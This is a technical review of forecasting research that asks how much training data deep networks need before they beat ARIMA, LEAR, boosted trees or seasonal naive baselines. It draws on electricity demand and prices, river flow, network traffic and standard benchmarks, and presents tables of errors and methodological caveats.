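Cerqueira and colleagues compared five statistical methods with five machine learning methods on 90 series, each cut to 1,000 observations. The statistical methods were ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, a seasonal naive method and TBATS, a smoothing model for several overlapping cycles. The machine learning methods were a random forest, a rule-based regression, a Gaussian process, a regression built from joined line segments, and a penalised linear regression. The training set started at 18 observations and grew along the series, and the methods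 always forecast the values that came next.

At each training size, the researchers ranked the ten methods on every series from 1 (most accurate) to 10 and averaged the ranks. For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods led only when the training set had no more than 144 observations, the maximum length in the earlier study. At 18 steps ahead, the statistical methods and the others were roughly even, and ARIMA had the best average rank, 4.77.

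The one-step result supports the objection that the 2018 ranking held for short series but may not hold for longer ones. The 18-step result supports it less well, because 1,000 observations were not enough to put the flexible methods clearly ahead. ARIMA's lead at 18 steps was also modest. Its average rank was 4.77, and ten equally good methods would each average 5.5, so other methods often beat it. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, since a method gains one place whether it wins by a tenth of a percent or by half.

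The reply tested no neural networks, so its learning curves do not show that an LSTM would have overtaken ARIMA at 144 observations, or at 1,000. Six of the ten machine learning methods in the 2018 study were neural networks, and the only machine learning method the two studies share is the Gaussian process.

A threshold is also hard to read from these curves because the test points move later in the series as the training set grows, so a change in the ranking could partly come from a change in the series itself. To build a learning curve for a pretrained model, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) instead keeps the test period fixed and removes the oldest data, cutting monthly series to their last 24, 48 or 96 observations. Cerqueira and colleagues add caveats about using their result to set a minimum length.

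### What the M4 and M5 competitions add

People often cite the next two M competitions as the point at which machine learning caught up. M4 compared 61 methods on 100,000 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M4 Competition*, 2020). The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM that learned from many series together. Its average sMAPE was almost 10 percent lower than that of the benchmark, a combination of simple forecasts, according to the organisers' first summary, *The M4 Competition* (2018). The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, with weights set by a learning algorithm.

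None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the benchmark, and only one beat Naive 2. But this was a poor test of deep models. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues later wrote in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (2022) that no M4 participant used a deep learning model, apparently not counting the hybrid.

In M5, held in 2020, flexible models took the top three places, by contrast. The competition used 42,840 series of daily Walmart sales over about 5.4 years. Of these, 30,490 each covered a single product in a single store, and the rest were sums of those. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner averaged boosted trees and had an error 22.4 percent below that of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing. Second place went to boosted trees adjusted with forecasts from a deep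 network, and third to an average of 43 LSTM networks, with an error 20.2 percent below the benchmark's.

These wins don't show how long a series must be before flexible models catch up, because other things changed along with series length. The M5 series were more than ten times as long as the monthly M3 series, but participants could also use prices, promotions and holidays, and practically all of the 50 best entries trained on many series at once. For the product-store series, that means up to 58 million daily values. Training on many series can help a network even when each one is short.

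The 50 best entries improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40 percent for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3 percent for individual products, whose sales are erratic and often zero. Although a flexible model won with nearly 2,000 days of data, only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5 percent) beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. The organisers did not know what methods most teams had used, but they assumed that most were familiar with machine learning.

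### Learning curves with neural networks

A direct test is to train networks from scratch on different amounts of the same data. Zheng, Bagloee and Sarvi (2025) did this in *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning*, forecasting hourly road traffic 30 days ahead at a single location. They cut the training data from 20 months to 12 and then to 6, and kept the validation and test sets fixed. The networks, which included LSTMs and Informer, a Transformer, were less accurate with 12 months of data and markedly less accurate with 6. XGBoost's boosted trees still performed well with a single month.

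The networks could not be trained on two months of data because each training example needed 720 hours of input followed by 720 hours of target, or 60 days in total. Six months of hourly data provide about 2,900 such examples, but only three that do not overlap. The trees used no past traffic values. They predicted each hour from calendar information, such as the time of day, the day of the week and whether it was a holiday, so every recorded hour gave one complete example.

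The comparison therefore depends as much on the choice of inputs as on the type of model. With the full training data, XGBoost had the lowest error at three of six sites, and a recurrent network with the same kind of calendar information had the lowest at the other three, as measured by the GEH statistic from traffic engineering. At one Melbourne site, an LSTM had a GEH of 11.19 without calendar information and 1.85 with it. The trees scored 1.57 there, so the calendar inputs made more difference than the choice between the LSTM and the trees. For this task, the best networks seem to catch up with the trees at around 20 months of data, or some 14,600 hourly values.

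In other settings, networks overtake simpler models on much shorter series. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) simulates data in which the outcome is a hump-shaped or wavy function of an input. A network combined with an ARMA model of the errors was usually the most accurate method even in small samples, and its advantage grew with sample length. The simulation favours the network, because the network's error model has the correct form and the inputs are known for the test period. But it shows that if the relation is strongly nonlinear, networks can already be more accurate at the shortest length tested.

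*A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) found a smaller advantage on real data, when forecasting how strongly stock prices would fluctuate the next day. The usual shallow model, HAR, is a linear regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month, with four coefficients. After training on 1,000 days with the same inputs, an average of ten networks with one hidden layer had a mean squared error 16.5 percent below HAR's. Ridge regression, which is also linear, had an error 13.5 percent below HAR's, so a better-regularised shallow model provided most of the network's apparent benefit. Networks with four hidden layers had a smaller advantage than those with one, with an error about 10 percent below HAR's.

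More data can also reverse the ranking of two deep models. In *ProtocolMatch* (2026), an LSTM and a Transformer learned to predict simulated systems of interacting spins. The Transformer's mean squared error was 0.007 lower than the LSTM's after training on 64 simulated runs, but 0.022 higher after training on 256. On one of the other tasks, a linear predictor beat both. All the models had 120 seconds of training time, so the reversal might not occur with longer training.

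### Why no single threshold follows

In these studies, the crossing point ranges from below the smallest sample to beyond a year of hourly data. The theory explains some of that spread. In the earlier linear example, the small model and the correct one tied at 276 rows, but doubling the noise variance moves the tie to 501. Small models should therefore keep their advantage for longer on noisy series.

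Competition results do not fit this neatly. The review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* concludes that machine learning is now superior in some areas, including series with high spectral entropy. The variation in such series is spread over many frequencies, which usually makes them hard to predict. Machine learning's success may be because the best recent competition entries learned from many series together, whereas the formula describes a model that learns from one.

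A threshold in observations also does not account for how many cycles a series covers. A thousand observations are 83 years of monthly data or six weeks of hourly data. A learning curve over many series usually has the number of observations on its horizontal axis, so it can combine series that cover hundreds of cycles with others that cover only a few.

Even for the same model, a longer history may not be better, since older relationships may no longer hold. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) trained Transformers on 6, 12 and 24 months of stock data, chosen by several different rules, to forecast returns minutes ahead. It advises against using one history length for every forecast target.

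The effect of the horizon is less clear. Cerqueira's flexible methods had an advantage at one step that had largely disappeared by 18 steps. Makridakis and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern when they returned to the 1,045 M3 series with deep networks, this time trained on all the series together. One month ahead, an ensemble of 200 networks had an sMAPE of 8.55 percent, against 7.91 percent for the average of ARIMA and ETS. The ensemble became more accurate than that average in the fourth month, and at 18 months its sMAPE was 13.81 percent against 15.07 percent. *ModelRadar* (2025) also found that classical methods were more accurate at the first step and the NHITS network at the last.

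Part of the reason may be that statistical methods are usually fitted to reduce the error one step ahead, while these networks were trained to minimise the error over the whole horizon. To test this, Makridakis and colleagues fitted Holt's method in both ways. The version fitted for one step was better at short horizons and worse at long ones, although both had the same few parameters.

On a single short series, training a network to predict the whole horizon at once can reduce accuracy. In the 2018 study, a feedforward network that predicted all 18 months at once had an average sMAPE of 13.49 percent, compared with 12.29 percent for one that predicted a month at a time and used its forecasts as inputs for later months. With five inputs, the first network must fit 282 parameters rather than 78, using at most 104 training rows.

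Tuning can change a model's error by more than the gap between model families. In the 2018 study, the same feedforward network's one-step sMAPE ranged from 7.96 to 11.87 percent depending on the preprocessing, but the network and ARIMA differed by only 1.2 points in the main comparison. Radial basis function networks had an sMAPE of 9.57 percent in that study and 15.79 percent in an earlier study of the same series by other researchers. Two teams whose results differ this much for one type of model will also find different series lengths at which flexible models catch up.

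A forecaster can still draw a learning curve for each model on the series at hand, for example by training on 20, 30, 40 and 50 days of the 90-day electricity record and testing on the same later days each time. If the flexible model is behind but improving faster, it may overtake the simple one with more data. Estimating how much more it would need means extrapolating beyond the available record.

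## Which models win on short records in practice?

New meters, markets and river gauges start with no past data, and researchers in several fields have measured how much accuracy each type of model loses when the record is short. Their training sets run from three weeks to almost ten years. Which model wins depends on how long the record is, which seasons it covers, how noisy the series is and how carefully the researchers tuned each model.

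### Household electricity: six months or nine

An energy community is a group of households that share local power, often with a common battery. The battery's controller needs a forecast of the next day's demand to decide when to charge, but a new community has little data for training a forecasting model. Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues simulated this situation in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025), using smart-meter records from 4,500 London households from July 2012 to February 2014. They drew 20 random communities for each of five sizes between 1 and 100 households, and used the 50-household communities to test different training lengths.

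Each model predicted the 24 hourly values of the following day. The deep models were an LSTM, a Transformer and an xLSTM (a 2024 redesign of the LSTM), each with about 5,000 parameters. Their inputs were the calendar, the weather of the previous 24 hours, and demand one, two and three weeks earlier. The other two models were simple. The seasonal naive forecast, which the paper calls persistence, repeated the demand of seven days before. A nearest-neighbour method used the same inputs as the deep models, found the 40 most similar hours in the training data and averaged their demand, with more weight on the closest matches.

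The test period was October to December 2013, and the training data were the months immediately before it. These are the mean absolute errors as a percentage of average demand:

| Training data | Seasonal naive | Nearest neighbours | xLSTM | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.79 | 15.81 | 19.09 | 18.35 | 18.10 |
| 4 months | 12.79 | 15.79 | 17.32 | 16.34 | 16.40 |
| 6 months | 12.79 | 16.40 | 14.83 | 14.55 | 14.43 |
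| 9 months | 12.79 | 12.59 | 11.53 | 11.60 | 11.35 |
| 12 months | 12.79 | 11.24 | 10.94 | 10.79 | 10.78 |
| 15 months | 12.79 | 11.22 | 10.95 | 10.77 | 10.85 |

With up to six months of training data, copying last week's demand beat every network, but from nine months on every network did better. Pretraining the networks on synthetic demand profiles lowered their errors at two months, but copying last week's demand still won at every training length up to six months.

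Overfitting could plausibly explain the poor start, since two months contain only 61 days and the networks had thousands of parameters. But the nearest-neighbour method has no parameters to fit, and its error also stayed high up to six months, then dropped by almost four points. The season probably explains part of this, because the six-month training set runs from April to September and the nine-month set adds January to March. The threshold may therefore depend on having winter data rather than a sufficient number of days. If so, a community that started recording in October could reach it sooner.

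Moosbrugger and colleagues also checked whether the last quarter of 2013 was a representative test period. They used each quarter of that year in turn as the test set and trained on the other three, this time with pretrained networks. The best network, always the Transformer, had an error 12 to 17 percent below that of the seasonal naive forecast:

| Test quarter of 2013 | Seasonal naive | Nearest neighbours | Transformer |
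|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 14.02 | 13.70 | 11.73 |
| April–June | 14.54 | 14.12 | 12.00 |
| July–September | 11.89 | 11.96 | 10.03 |
| October–December | 12.79 | 12.59 | 11.20 |

When the test period is one of the first three quarters, some or all of the training data come from after it. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic and explains that the record was too short for anything else. Only the October–December test uses past data alone for training, and it has the smallest margin. The check supports the finding that nine months are enough for the networks, whichever quarter is missing. It does not test the six-month result, because every run had nine months of training data from three different quarters.

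The conclusion is also limited because the study did not test linear regression, exponential smoothing or boosted trees. A shallow model with the same weather and calendar inputs might have beaten the seasonal naive forecast on shorter records than the networks needed, or matched the networks on longer ones. With 12 months of data, even the nearest-neighbour method had an error only 4 percent higher than the Transformer's.

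Larger networks did not help. With 12 months of data and pretraining, the Transformer's error was 10.82 percent at about 200 parameters, 10.91 percent at 5,000 and 11.19 percent at 80,000. The LSTM's error rose from 10.84 percent at 5,000 parameters to 12.46 percent at 80,000, which is worse than nearest neighbours. Small networks can therefore suit short records, but at about 100 parameters both the LSTM and the Transformer had errors near 20 percent.

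The gain in accuracy saved little money when Moosbrugger and colleagues simulated a shared battery that charges when power is cheap. For 50 households, the battery cut energy costs by 8.06 percent with the LSTM's forecasts, 8.01 percent with nearest neighbours and 7.93 percent with the seasonal naive forecast. Perfect forecasts would have saved 8.79 percent. The battery's schedule depended mostly on the next day's prices, which were known in advance.

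### Electricity prices: eight weeks of data and 247 inputs

Electricity price records are shorter than they look. In Europe's day-ahead market, one auction a day sets the prices for all 24 hours of the following day. Sgarlato (2023) points out in *Statistical electricity price forecasting* that a year of hourly prices has 8,760 values but comes from only 365 auctions. Older auctions may also be misleading because power plants close and fuel costs change.

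The standard shallow model in this field is LEAR, the LASSO-estimated autoregressive model. It is a linear regression with a separate equation for each hour of the day. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, gave each equation 247 inputs: all the hourly prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, two series of published forecasts (of demand or wind power, for instance), and the day of the week. LASSO chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

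Σ(observed − forecast)² + λ Σ|θᵢ|

The penalty on absolute values sets many coefficients to exactly zero, whereas the ridge penalty only shrinks them. LEAR can therefore start with far more inputs than rows and keep only a few. With an eight-week training window, each equation has at most 56 rows for its 247 coefficients.

Lago and colleagues tested LEAR in five markets over two years, refitting it every day on the latest 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years or 4 years. They compared it with four versions of a feedforward network with two hidden layers, which always had four years of data. The errors below are relative to a forecast that repeats the price of a week earlier, so one minus each figure is the skill:

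| Market | LEAR, 8 weeks | LEAR, 4 years | LEAR, average of four windows | Best single network, 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 0.475 | 0.481 | 0.420 | 0.415 |
| PJM (eastern US) | 0.550 | 0.489 | 0.476 | 0.467 |
| Belgium | 0.682 | 0.653 | 0.604 | 0.597 |
| France | 0.638 | 0.597 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| Germany | 0.469 | 0.437 | 0.395 | 0.395 |

Cutting LEAR's history from four years to eight weeks raised its error by 4 to 12 percent in four markets and slightly lowered it in the Nordic one, so a well-regularised linear model needs surprisingly little data here. Averaging LEAR forecasts from two short and two long windows worked better than any single window and was almost as accurate as the best single network. An average of four networks was still 2 to 8 percent better in every market.

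The table reports absolute errors, which favours the networks because they were trained to minimise them, while LEAR minimises squared errors. By RMSE, LEAR with 12 weeks of data beat all four networks in France and three of the four in Belgium, even though the networks had four years of data. The study never shortened the networks' history, so it does not show how they would have done with 12 weeks.

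### The same network wins in one market and loses in another

O'Connor, Collins and colleagues (2024) shortened the networks' history in *Electricity Price Forecasting in the Irish Balancing Market*. In a balancing market, the grid operator buys last-minute changes in supply and demand, so prices are much more erratic than day-ahead prices. One afternoon in January 2021, the Irish price jumped from about €360 to €1,223 per megawatt-hour between consecutive half-hour periods.

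The researchers forecast the next eight hours of half-hourly prices with data from 2019 to 2022. They retrained every model every eight hours on the latest 30, 60, 90 or 365 days. The mean absolute errors, in euros per megawatt-hour, were:

| Model | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 35.95 | 34.12 | 33.57 | 32.82 |
| Boosted trees | 35.35 | 34.40 | 34.29 | 33.71 |
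| Random forest | 36.15 | 35.24 | 34.92 | 34.66 |
| Feedforward network | 40.14 | 38.67 | 38.31 | 37.41 |
| Network with an LSTM branch | 41.42 | 40.89 | 40.35 | 38.28 |

Boosted trees had the lowest error with 30 days of data, and LEAR had the lowest from 60 days on. The differences between LEAR, the boosted trees and the random forest were not statistically significant, but all three were significantly better than both networks. The naive forecast had an error of 51.96, but it was a weak baseline because it repeated the previous eight hours, so it used night prices to predict the morning.

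The networks did not catch up with LEAR as the window grew, which suggests that a lack of data was not their main problem. The feedforward network's error was 12 percent above LEAR's with 30 days of data and 14 percent above it with 365. Yet the same type of network beat LEAR in the Irish day-ahead market over the same period, with an error of €7.34 against €10.15.

The difference between the two markets seems to be the noise. According to O'Connor and colleagues, the networks overfitted recent price spikes and tended to predict that a sharp rise would continue, which was often wrong. LEAR forecast cautiously and rarely tried to predict a spike. The networks were more accurate at night, when prices are calmer, and the feedforward network also beat LEAR and the boosted trees in the first three months of the test, which were the least volatile. This fits the formula for estimation error, which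 grows with the noise variance.

The tuning was unequal, however. The researchers reset LEAR's penalty every day but chose the networks' settings only once every three months. The networks also needed part of each training window as validation data, which took 30 days of the 365-day window and a quarter of each shorter one, about a week of a 30-day record. LEAR needed no separate validation set because it chose its penalty with the Akaike information criterion, a formula that adds an amount for each coefficient to the training error. This is a practical advantage of the shallow model on a short record, but it means that the two types of model did not learn from the same number of days.

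### A year of prices before, during and after a crisis

Two price models can also change places when the market changes. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, compared LEAR with a two-hidden-layer network of the kind Lago and colleagues used, both trained on a moving window of one year of German prices. The test ran from January 2021 to January 2024 and included the European energy crisis. The mean absolute errors, in euros per megawatt-hour, were:

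| Period | LEAR | Two-hidden-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis (January–August 2021) | 7.88 | 6.56 |
| Crisis (September 2021 – mid-January 2023) | 32.54 | 29.76 |
| After the crisis (mid-January 2023 – mid-January 2024) | 17.01 | 17.73 |

Before the crisis, the network's error was 17 percent lower than LEAR's. This is one of the clearer wins for a deep model on a short record, since a year contains only 365 auctions and both models used the same window length. After the crisis, the network's error was 4 percent higher than LEAR's. At the start of that period, the training window was almost entirely crisis prices, so the network may have learned relations that no longer held.

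El Mahtout and Ziel mainly tested their own models, comparing them with LEAR and the two-hidden-layer network on German and Spanish prices from January 2023 to January 2025. Their best models averaged ten small networks, most with a single hidden layer and a direct linear path from input to output. These models' errors were 17 percent lower than the two-hidden-layer network's in Germany and 14 percent lower in Spain.

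Architecture alone cannot explain those margins. The new models used tuned window lengths, while both competitors used a fixed window of two years. The new models also received solar and wind power as separate inputs, while LEAR and the larger network received only their sum. Even the simplest new model, a linear regression with about 16 coefficients per hour, beat the larger network by 1 percent in Germany and 5 percent in Spain.

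A fairer comparison is between the new models themselves, because El Mahtout and Ziel tuned them all in the same way:

| Single model | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, about 16 coefficients per hour | 13.86 | 11.97 |
| One hidden layer | 13.07 | 11.57 |
| One hidden layer plus the linear path | 12.39 | 11.69 |

Nonlinearity lowered the error by 2 to 11 percent, less than the headline margins. It is also unclear how much history these models used, because each daily update after the first fit started from the previous day's parameters. The network therefore retained some information from data that had left its training window.

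### River flow: more years or more rivers

Hydrologists can make up for a short record at one river with records from other rivers. In *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019) varied the record length and the number of basins separately, using CAMELS, a collection of daily flow records from US river basins. They trained boosted trees and an LSTM on 3, 6 or 9 years of data from 13, 26, 53, 265 or 531 basins, and tested them on the same basins in the ten years before the training period. Both models estimated each day's flow from the weather up to that day and 27 fixed properties of the basin, such as its slope and soil, without using past flow.

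Hydrologists measure accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. This is a skill score based on squared errors, with the average observed flow as the baseline. The median scores for part of the experiment were:

| Basins | Trees, 3 years | LSTM, 3 years | Trees, 9 years | LSTM, 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 53 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 531 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

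The LSTM had a higher median than the trees in all 15 combinations of years and basins, but the difference was not statistically significant with 13 basins and three or six years of data. Having far more parameters than training rows did not make the LSTM do worse than the trees. An LSTM of this width (256 units) has roughly 200,000 parameters, and the smallest training set had about 14,000 daily rows.

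Adding years seemed to help more than adding basins. The LSTM scored 0.63 with nine years from 13 basins (about 43,000 rows), but only 0.56 with three years from 53 basins (about 58,000 rows). Gauch and colleagues also noticed this pattern, although they had few pairs of similar size to compare. One would expect it if the number of yearly cycles matters more than the number of rows, because basins in the same country share many of their wet and dry years.

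Other researchers had calibrated mHM, a traditional hydrological model, separately for each basin on nine years of data. It was more accurate than both machine learning models when they were trained on nine years of data from only 13 basins. The LSTM was more accurate than mHM at 53 basins, while the trees roughly matched it only at 531.

The LSTM's good results on small data sets depended on tuning the length of its input. When trained on three years of data from 13 basins, it did best with only the last 10 days of weather as input. With the largest training sets, it did best with a full year. In the first version of the study, which used a fixed input length, the LSTM performed worse than the tree-based models on small data sets.

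But Gauch and colleagues appear to have chosen the input length using scores from the test period, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. They tried five lengths for the LSTM and three for the trees, which gave the LSTM more chances to benefit from this choice. They tuned the trees more in other respects, using a random search of 5,000 combinations of settings for each input length, while the LSTM largely followed the code of an earlier study.

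Gauch and colleagues trained no model on a single basin, because earlier research had convinced them there was never a reason to. Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, found an exception in southern Africa. They trained LSTMs on almost ten years of data from 53 gauges. The best LSTM trained on all the gauges had a median score of only 0.11, and at 16 of them it did worse than predicting the average flow.

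At a gauge just below a dam, an LSTM trained on that gauge alone scored 0.38, and one trained on all gauges with the same inputs scored 0.26. With weather inputs only, the scores were 0.31 and 0.01. This is probably because the dam's operators decide when to release water, so flow at this gauge does not follow rainfall as it does elsewhere. Adding the dam's water level to the weather inputs raised the single-gauge score from 0.31 to 0.42. The result shows that records from other rivers can make a forecast worse when those rivers behave differently, but it comes from one gauge, and the study has no shallow model to compare with the LSTM.

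Another way to make up for missing data is to build knowledge of the process into the model. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) represents a river basin as a single store of water that fills with rain and empties through drainage and evaporation, at rates set by a few learned parameters. Across 15 US basins, the best versions came close to the accuracy of an LSTM. Sgarlato applied the same idea to electricity prices by forecasting demand and renewable generation, then using an estimated supply curve to turn them into a price. This reduced the error during daytime hours compared with a regression on raw weather data.

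### Network traffic: three weeks of history

Internet traffic has strong daily and weekly cycles, so both repeat several times in a few weeks of data. Babai, Babai and Okamura (2026), in *Which Deep Learner?*, compared 12 forecasting models and three simple baselines on four real traffic data sets. They put the threshold for data-efficient models at about three weeks of history, where the models' error was about 6 percent higher than with twelve weeks.

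The data-efficient group includes both shallow and deep models. Among them are the linear model DLinear, the feedforward network TiDE, and Transformers that process the series in short segments, such as PatchTST. Sequential models, which process the window step by step, lost more accuracy when their history was cut, and so did N-BEATS, another feedforward network. How a model processes its input window therefore mattered more than whether it was deep.

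The threshold reflects how much accuracy each model loses relative to its own result with a longer history, not the point at which networks overtake exponential smoothing or a seasonal naive forecast. It depends on the weekly cycle, so it does not apply to household demand, which also varies over the year.

Babai and colleagues also found that tuning had a larger effect than the extra nine weeks. It improved PatchTST by about 17 percent on average and TimeXer, a Transformer that also uses external variables, by about 18 percent, while DLinear gained little. A comparison with default settings would therefore understate how well the Transformers can perform. But tuning requires validation data, and a forecaster with three weeks of history has very little to spare, so it may not be possible to match a well-tuned Transformer's results on a short record.

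### Winners by training length

The margins below are differences in mean absolute error, except for river flow, where they are differences in the median skill score. The last column gives the main reason for caution.

| Series | Training data | More accurate model | Margin | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household demand | 2 months | Seasonal naive | 29% below the best network | Training data contain no winter |
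| Household demand | 6 months | Seasonal naive | 11% below the best network | Training data contain no winter |
| Household demand | 9 months | Transformer | 11% below seasonal naive | No linear model or boosted trees |
| Irish balancing price | 30 days | Boosted trees | 12% below the best network | Networks gave up a quarter of the data for validation |
| Irish balancing price | 365 days | LEAR | 12% below the best network | LEAR tuned daily, networks quarterly |
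| German day-ahead price, before the crisis | 1 year | Two-hidden-layer network | 17% below LEAR | Test of only eight months |
| German day-ahead price, after the crisis | 1 year | LEAR | 4% below the network | Training data include crisis prices |
| River flow, 13 basins | 3 years | LSTM and boosted trees level | 0.02, not significant | Input length chosen on the test period |
| River flow, 531 basins | 9 years | LSTM | 0.08 above boosted trees | Input length chosen on the test period |

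With a year of data, networks won on the calmer series, household demand and German prices before the crisis, and lost on the more volatile ones, Irish balancing prices and German prices after the crisis. On records of six months or less, no network trained from scratch had the lowest error in any of these comparisons, but that evidence comes from only two series, one of which had no winter in its training set. Only the Irish study compared a regularised linear regression, boosted trees and neural networks on the same short histories with the same inputs.

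## How few parameters suffice on the standard benchmarks?

Much of the research on long-horizon forecasting relies on the same few public data sets. They include records from electricity transformers (ETT), the electricity use of 321 customers (Electricity), road occupancy at 862 sensors (Traffic), 21 weather variables at ten-minute intervals (Weather) and eight daily exchange rates (Exchange).

After Informer appeared in 2021, the leading models on these data sets were increasingly complex Transformers. In 2023, Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that a single linear layer was competitive with them. DLinear is one of the models from that paper. Transformers have improved since, but researchers have also shrunk linear models from about half a million weights to fewer than a thousand.

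### Folding a series by its period

A linear map from the last 720 hours to the next 720 has 720 × 720 = 518,400 weights, excluding constants, because every future hour has its own weight for every past hour. Period folding removes nearly all of them by assuming a daily cycle. It arranges the 720 past hours as a table of 30 days by 24 hours and predicts each hour of the day only from earlier values at that hour. For example, the forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow is a weighted sum of the last 30 values recorded at 3 p.m.

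For one hour of the day, mapping 30 past values to 30 future ones takes 30 × 30 = 900 weights. Separate weights for each of the 24 hours would make 21,600, but folding uses the same 900 for every hour. This is 24 × 24 = 576 times fewer than a full linear map from 720 past hours to 720 future ones. With a horizon of 96 hours, or four days, the folded map takes 30 × 4 = 120 weights.

This loses little if the series is a fixed daily pattern plus a slowly changing level. The values at three o'clock are then a constant plus the level, so the map only has to forecast the level. The daily pattern passes from the input window into the forecast, so the weights do not have to store it.

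Several published models build on this idea. SparseTSF adds a smoothing filter of 25 weights, which lets neighbouring hours contribute, for a total of 925. TimeBase compresses the 30 past values to 6 numbers and expands these to 30 forecasts, which takes (30 × 6 + 6) + (6 × 30 + 30) = 396 parameters, including constants. *SVTIME* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the sharing by giving each part of the day its own map, and reports a substantial gain in accuracy from this change. With four parts, the example above would need 3,600 weights.

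### A test without neural networks

Published comparisons usually change the architecture, the training method and the tuning together. Ait Yahia and colleagues isolated the effect of folding by fitting every map with ridge regression, which has an exact solution. They used a look-back window of 720 steps on eight data sets, subtracted each window's mean, fitted one map for all channels and chose the ridge penalty on the validation set. The table shows some of their mean squared errors on the rescaled data. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last day, except on Exchange, where it repeats the last value.

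| Data set | Horizon (steps) | Seasonal naive | Folded map (weights) | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.512 | 0.371 (120) | 0.373 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.655 | 0.426 (900) | 0.434 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.391 | 0.293 (120) | 0.271 |
| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.263 | 0.198 (30) | 0.162 |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.367 | 0.206 (900) | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 720 | 1.185 | 0.451 (900) | 0.449 |
| Weather | 720 | 0.443 | 0.348 (25) | 0.320 |
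| Exchange | 96 | 0.081 | 0.105 (120) | 0.084 |
| Exchange | 720 | 0.810 | 0.968 (900) | 0.916 |

At a 720-hour horizon, the folded map was about 2 percent more accurate than the full map on ETTh1 and at most 1.5 percent less accurate on Electricity and Traffic. So on hourly data with a stable daily cycle, a linear model with 900 weights can forecast about as accurately as one with 518,400.

The full map's strong performance is perhaps more surprising, because the twelve months of ETTh1 training data contain only six non-overlapping pairs of a 30-day input and a 30-day target. But the full map consists of 720 separate regressions with 720 weights each, the seven channels share these weights, and the ridge penalty constrains them further. The folded map has 30 regressions with 30 weights each, and every hour of the day supplies examples for them. Using so many fewer weights reduced the error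 by only 2 percent, so estimation error was probably not a serious problem for the full map with this much training data.

The seasonal naive forecast is a weak baseline here because it repeats a single day, including anything unusual about it, across the whole horizon. On Traffic it also misses the weekly cycle, so a forecast made on a Sunday repeats Sunday's pattern for 30 days. Averaging each hour of the day over the last 30 days would give a stronger baseline that also has no parameters to fit. This average is the folded map with every weight fixed at 1/30. The learned maps' errors were 21 to 68 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's on every data set except Exchange, but part of that margin may come from averaging several days.

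Ait Yahia and colleagues also restricted the input by describing each window as a sum of waves and keeping only the slowest ones. In a window of 720 hours, a daily wave completes 30 cycles. On ETTh1 at the long horizon, the error was 0.71 when the cutoff excluded this wave, 0.51 when the map received the 32 slowest components, and 0.45 with 64, which include the wave that repeats twice a day. With 128 components the error was 0.432, the same as with the full map. Nearly all the information a linear model uses on this data set is therefore in the daily pattern and slower changes.

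### Where folding fails

On ETTm2, which has a value every 15 minutes, the folded map's error at 96 steps was 22 percent higher than the full map's. On Weather, it was 27 percent higher at 96 steps and 9 percent higher at 720. A likely reason is that when data is sampled this often, the latest values are very informative about the next few steps. The temperature at 11:50 pm predicts the temperature at midnight better than midnight temperatures from earlier days do, but a daily fold cannot use it. A shorter fold can use some of these recent values. With a period of two steps, the folded map's error on Weather was within 0.5 percent of the full map's.

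Exchange has no stable cycle, and repeating the last value beat both linear maps there, but this result depends on the set-up. Sun and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each currency, with its own look-back window of at most 320 days. Their errors were 0.077 at 96 days and 0.549 at 720, both lower than from repeating the last value. However, they chose the windows that gave the lowest test error, which makes these figures too favourable. The test period has only about 1,500 days, enough for two 720-day stretches that do not overlap, so no ranking at that horizon is very reliable.

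On Traffic, the full linear map is hardly better than a folded one, so folding is not the main problem. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which every model had a look-back window of 720 hours. The average errors were 0.386 for PhaseFormer, a small nonlinear model that folds the series and lets different hours exchange information, 0.394 for PatchTST, and 0.410 to 0.418 for three small linear models. The gap suggests that a linear form misses something on this data set. On Electricity, the linear models had errors of 0.167 to 0.172, about the same as PatchTST's 0.169, although PhaseFormer reached 0.160.

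### How the comparison moves the result

Look-back length can affect error more than the choice of model. CycleNet-Linear, a linear forecaster that first subtracts a learned cycle, had an average error of 0.486 on Traffic with 96 hours of input and 0.406 with 720. That 0.080 improvement is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models in the Traffic comparison above. A 96-hour window covers four days, so it never contains a full week. A longer window is not always better, though, since the same model did best on ETTh1 with 336 hours.

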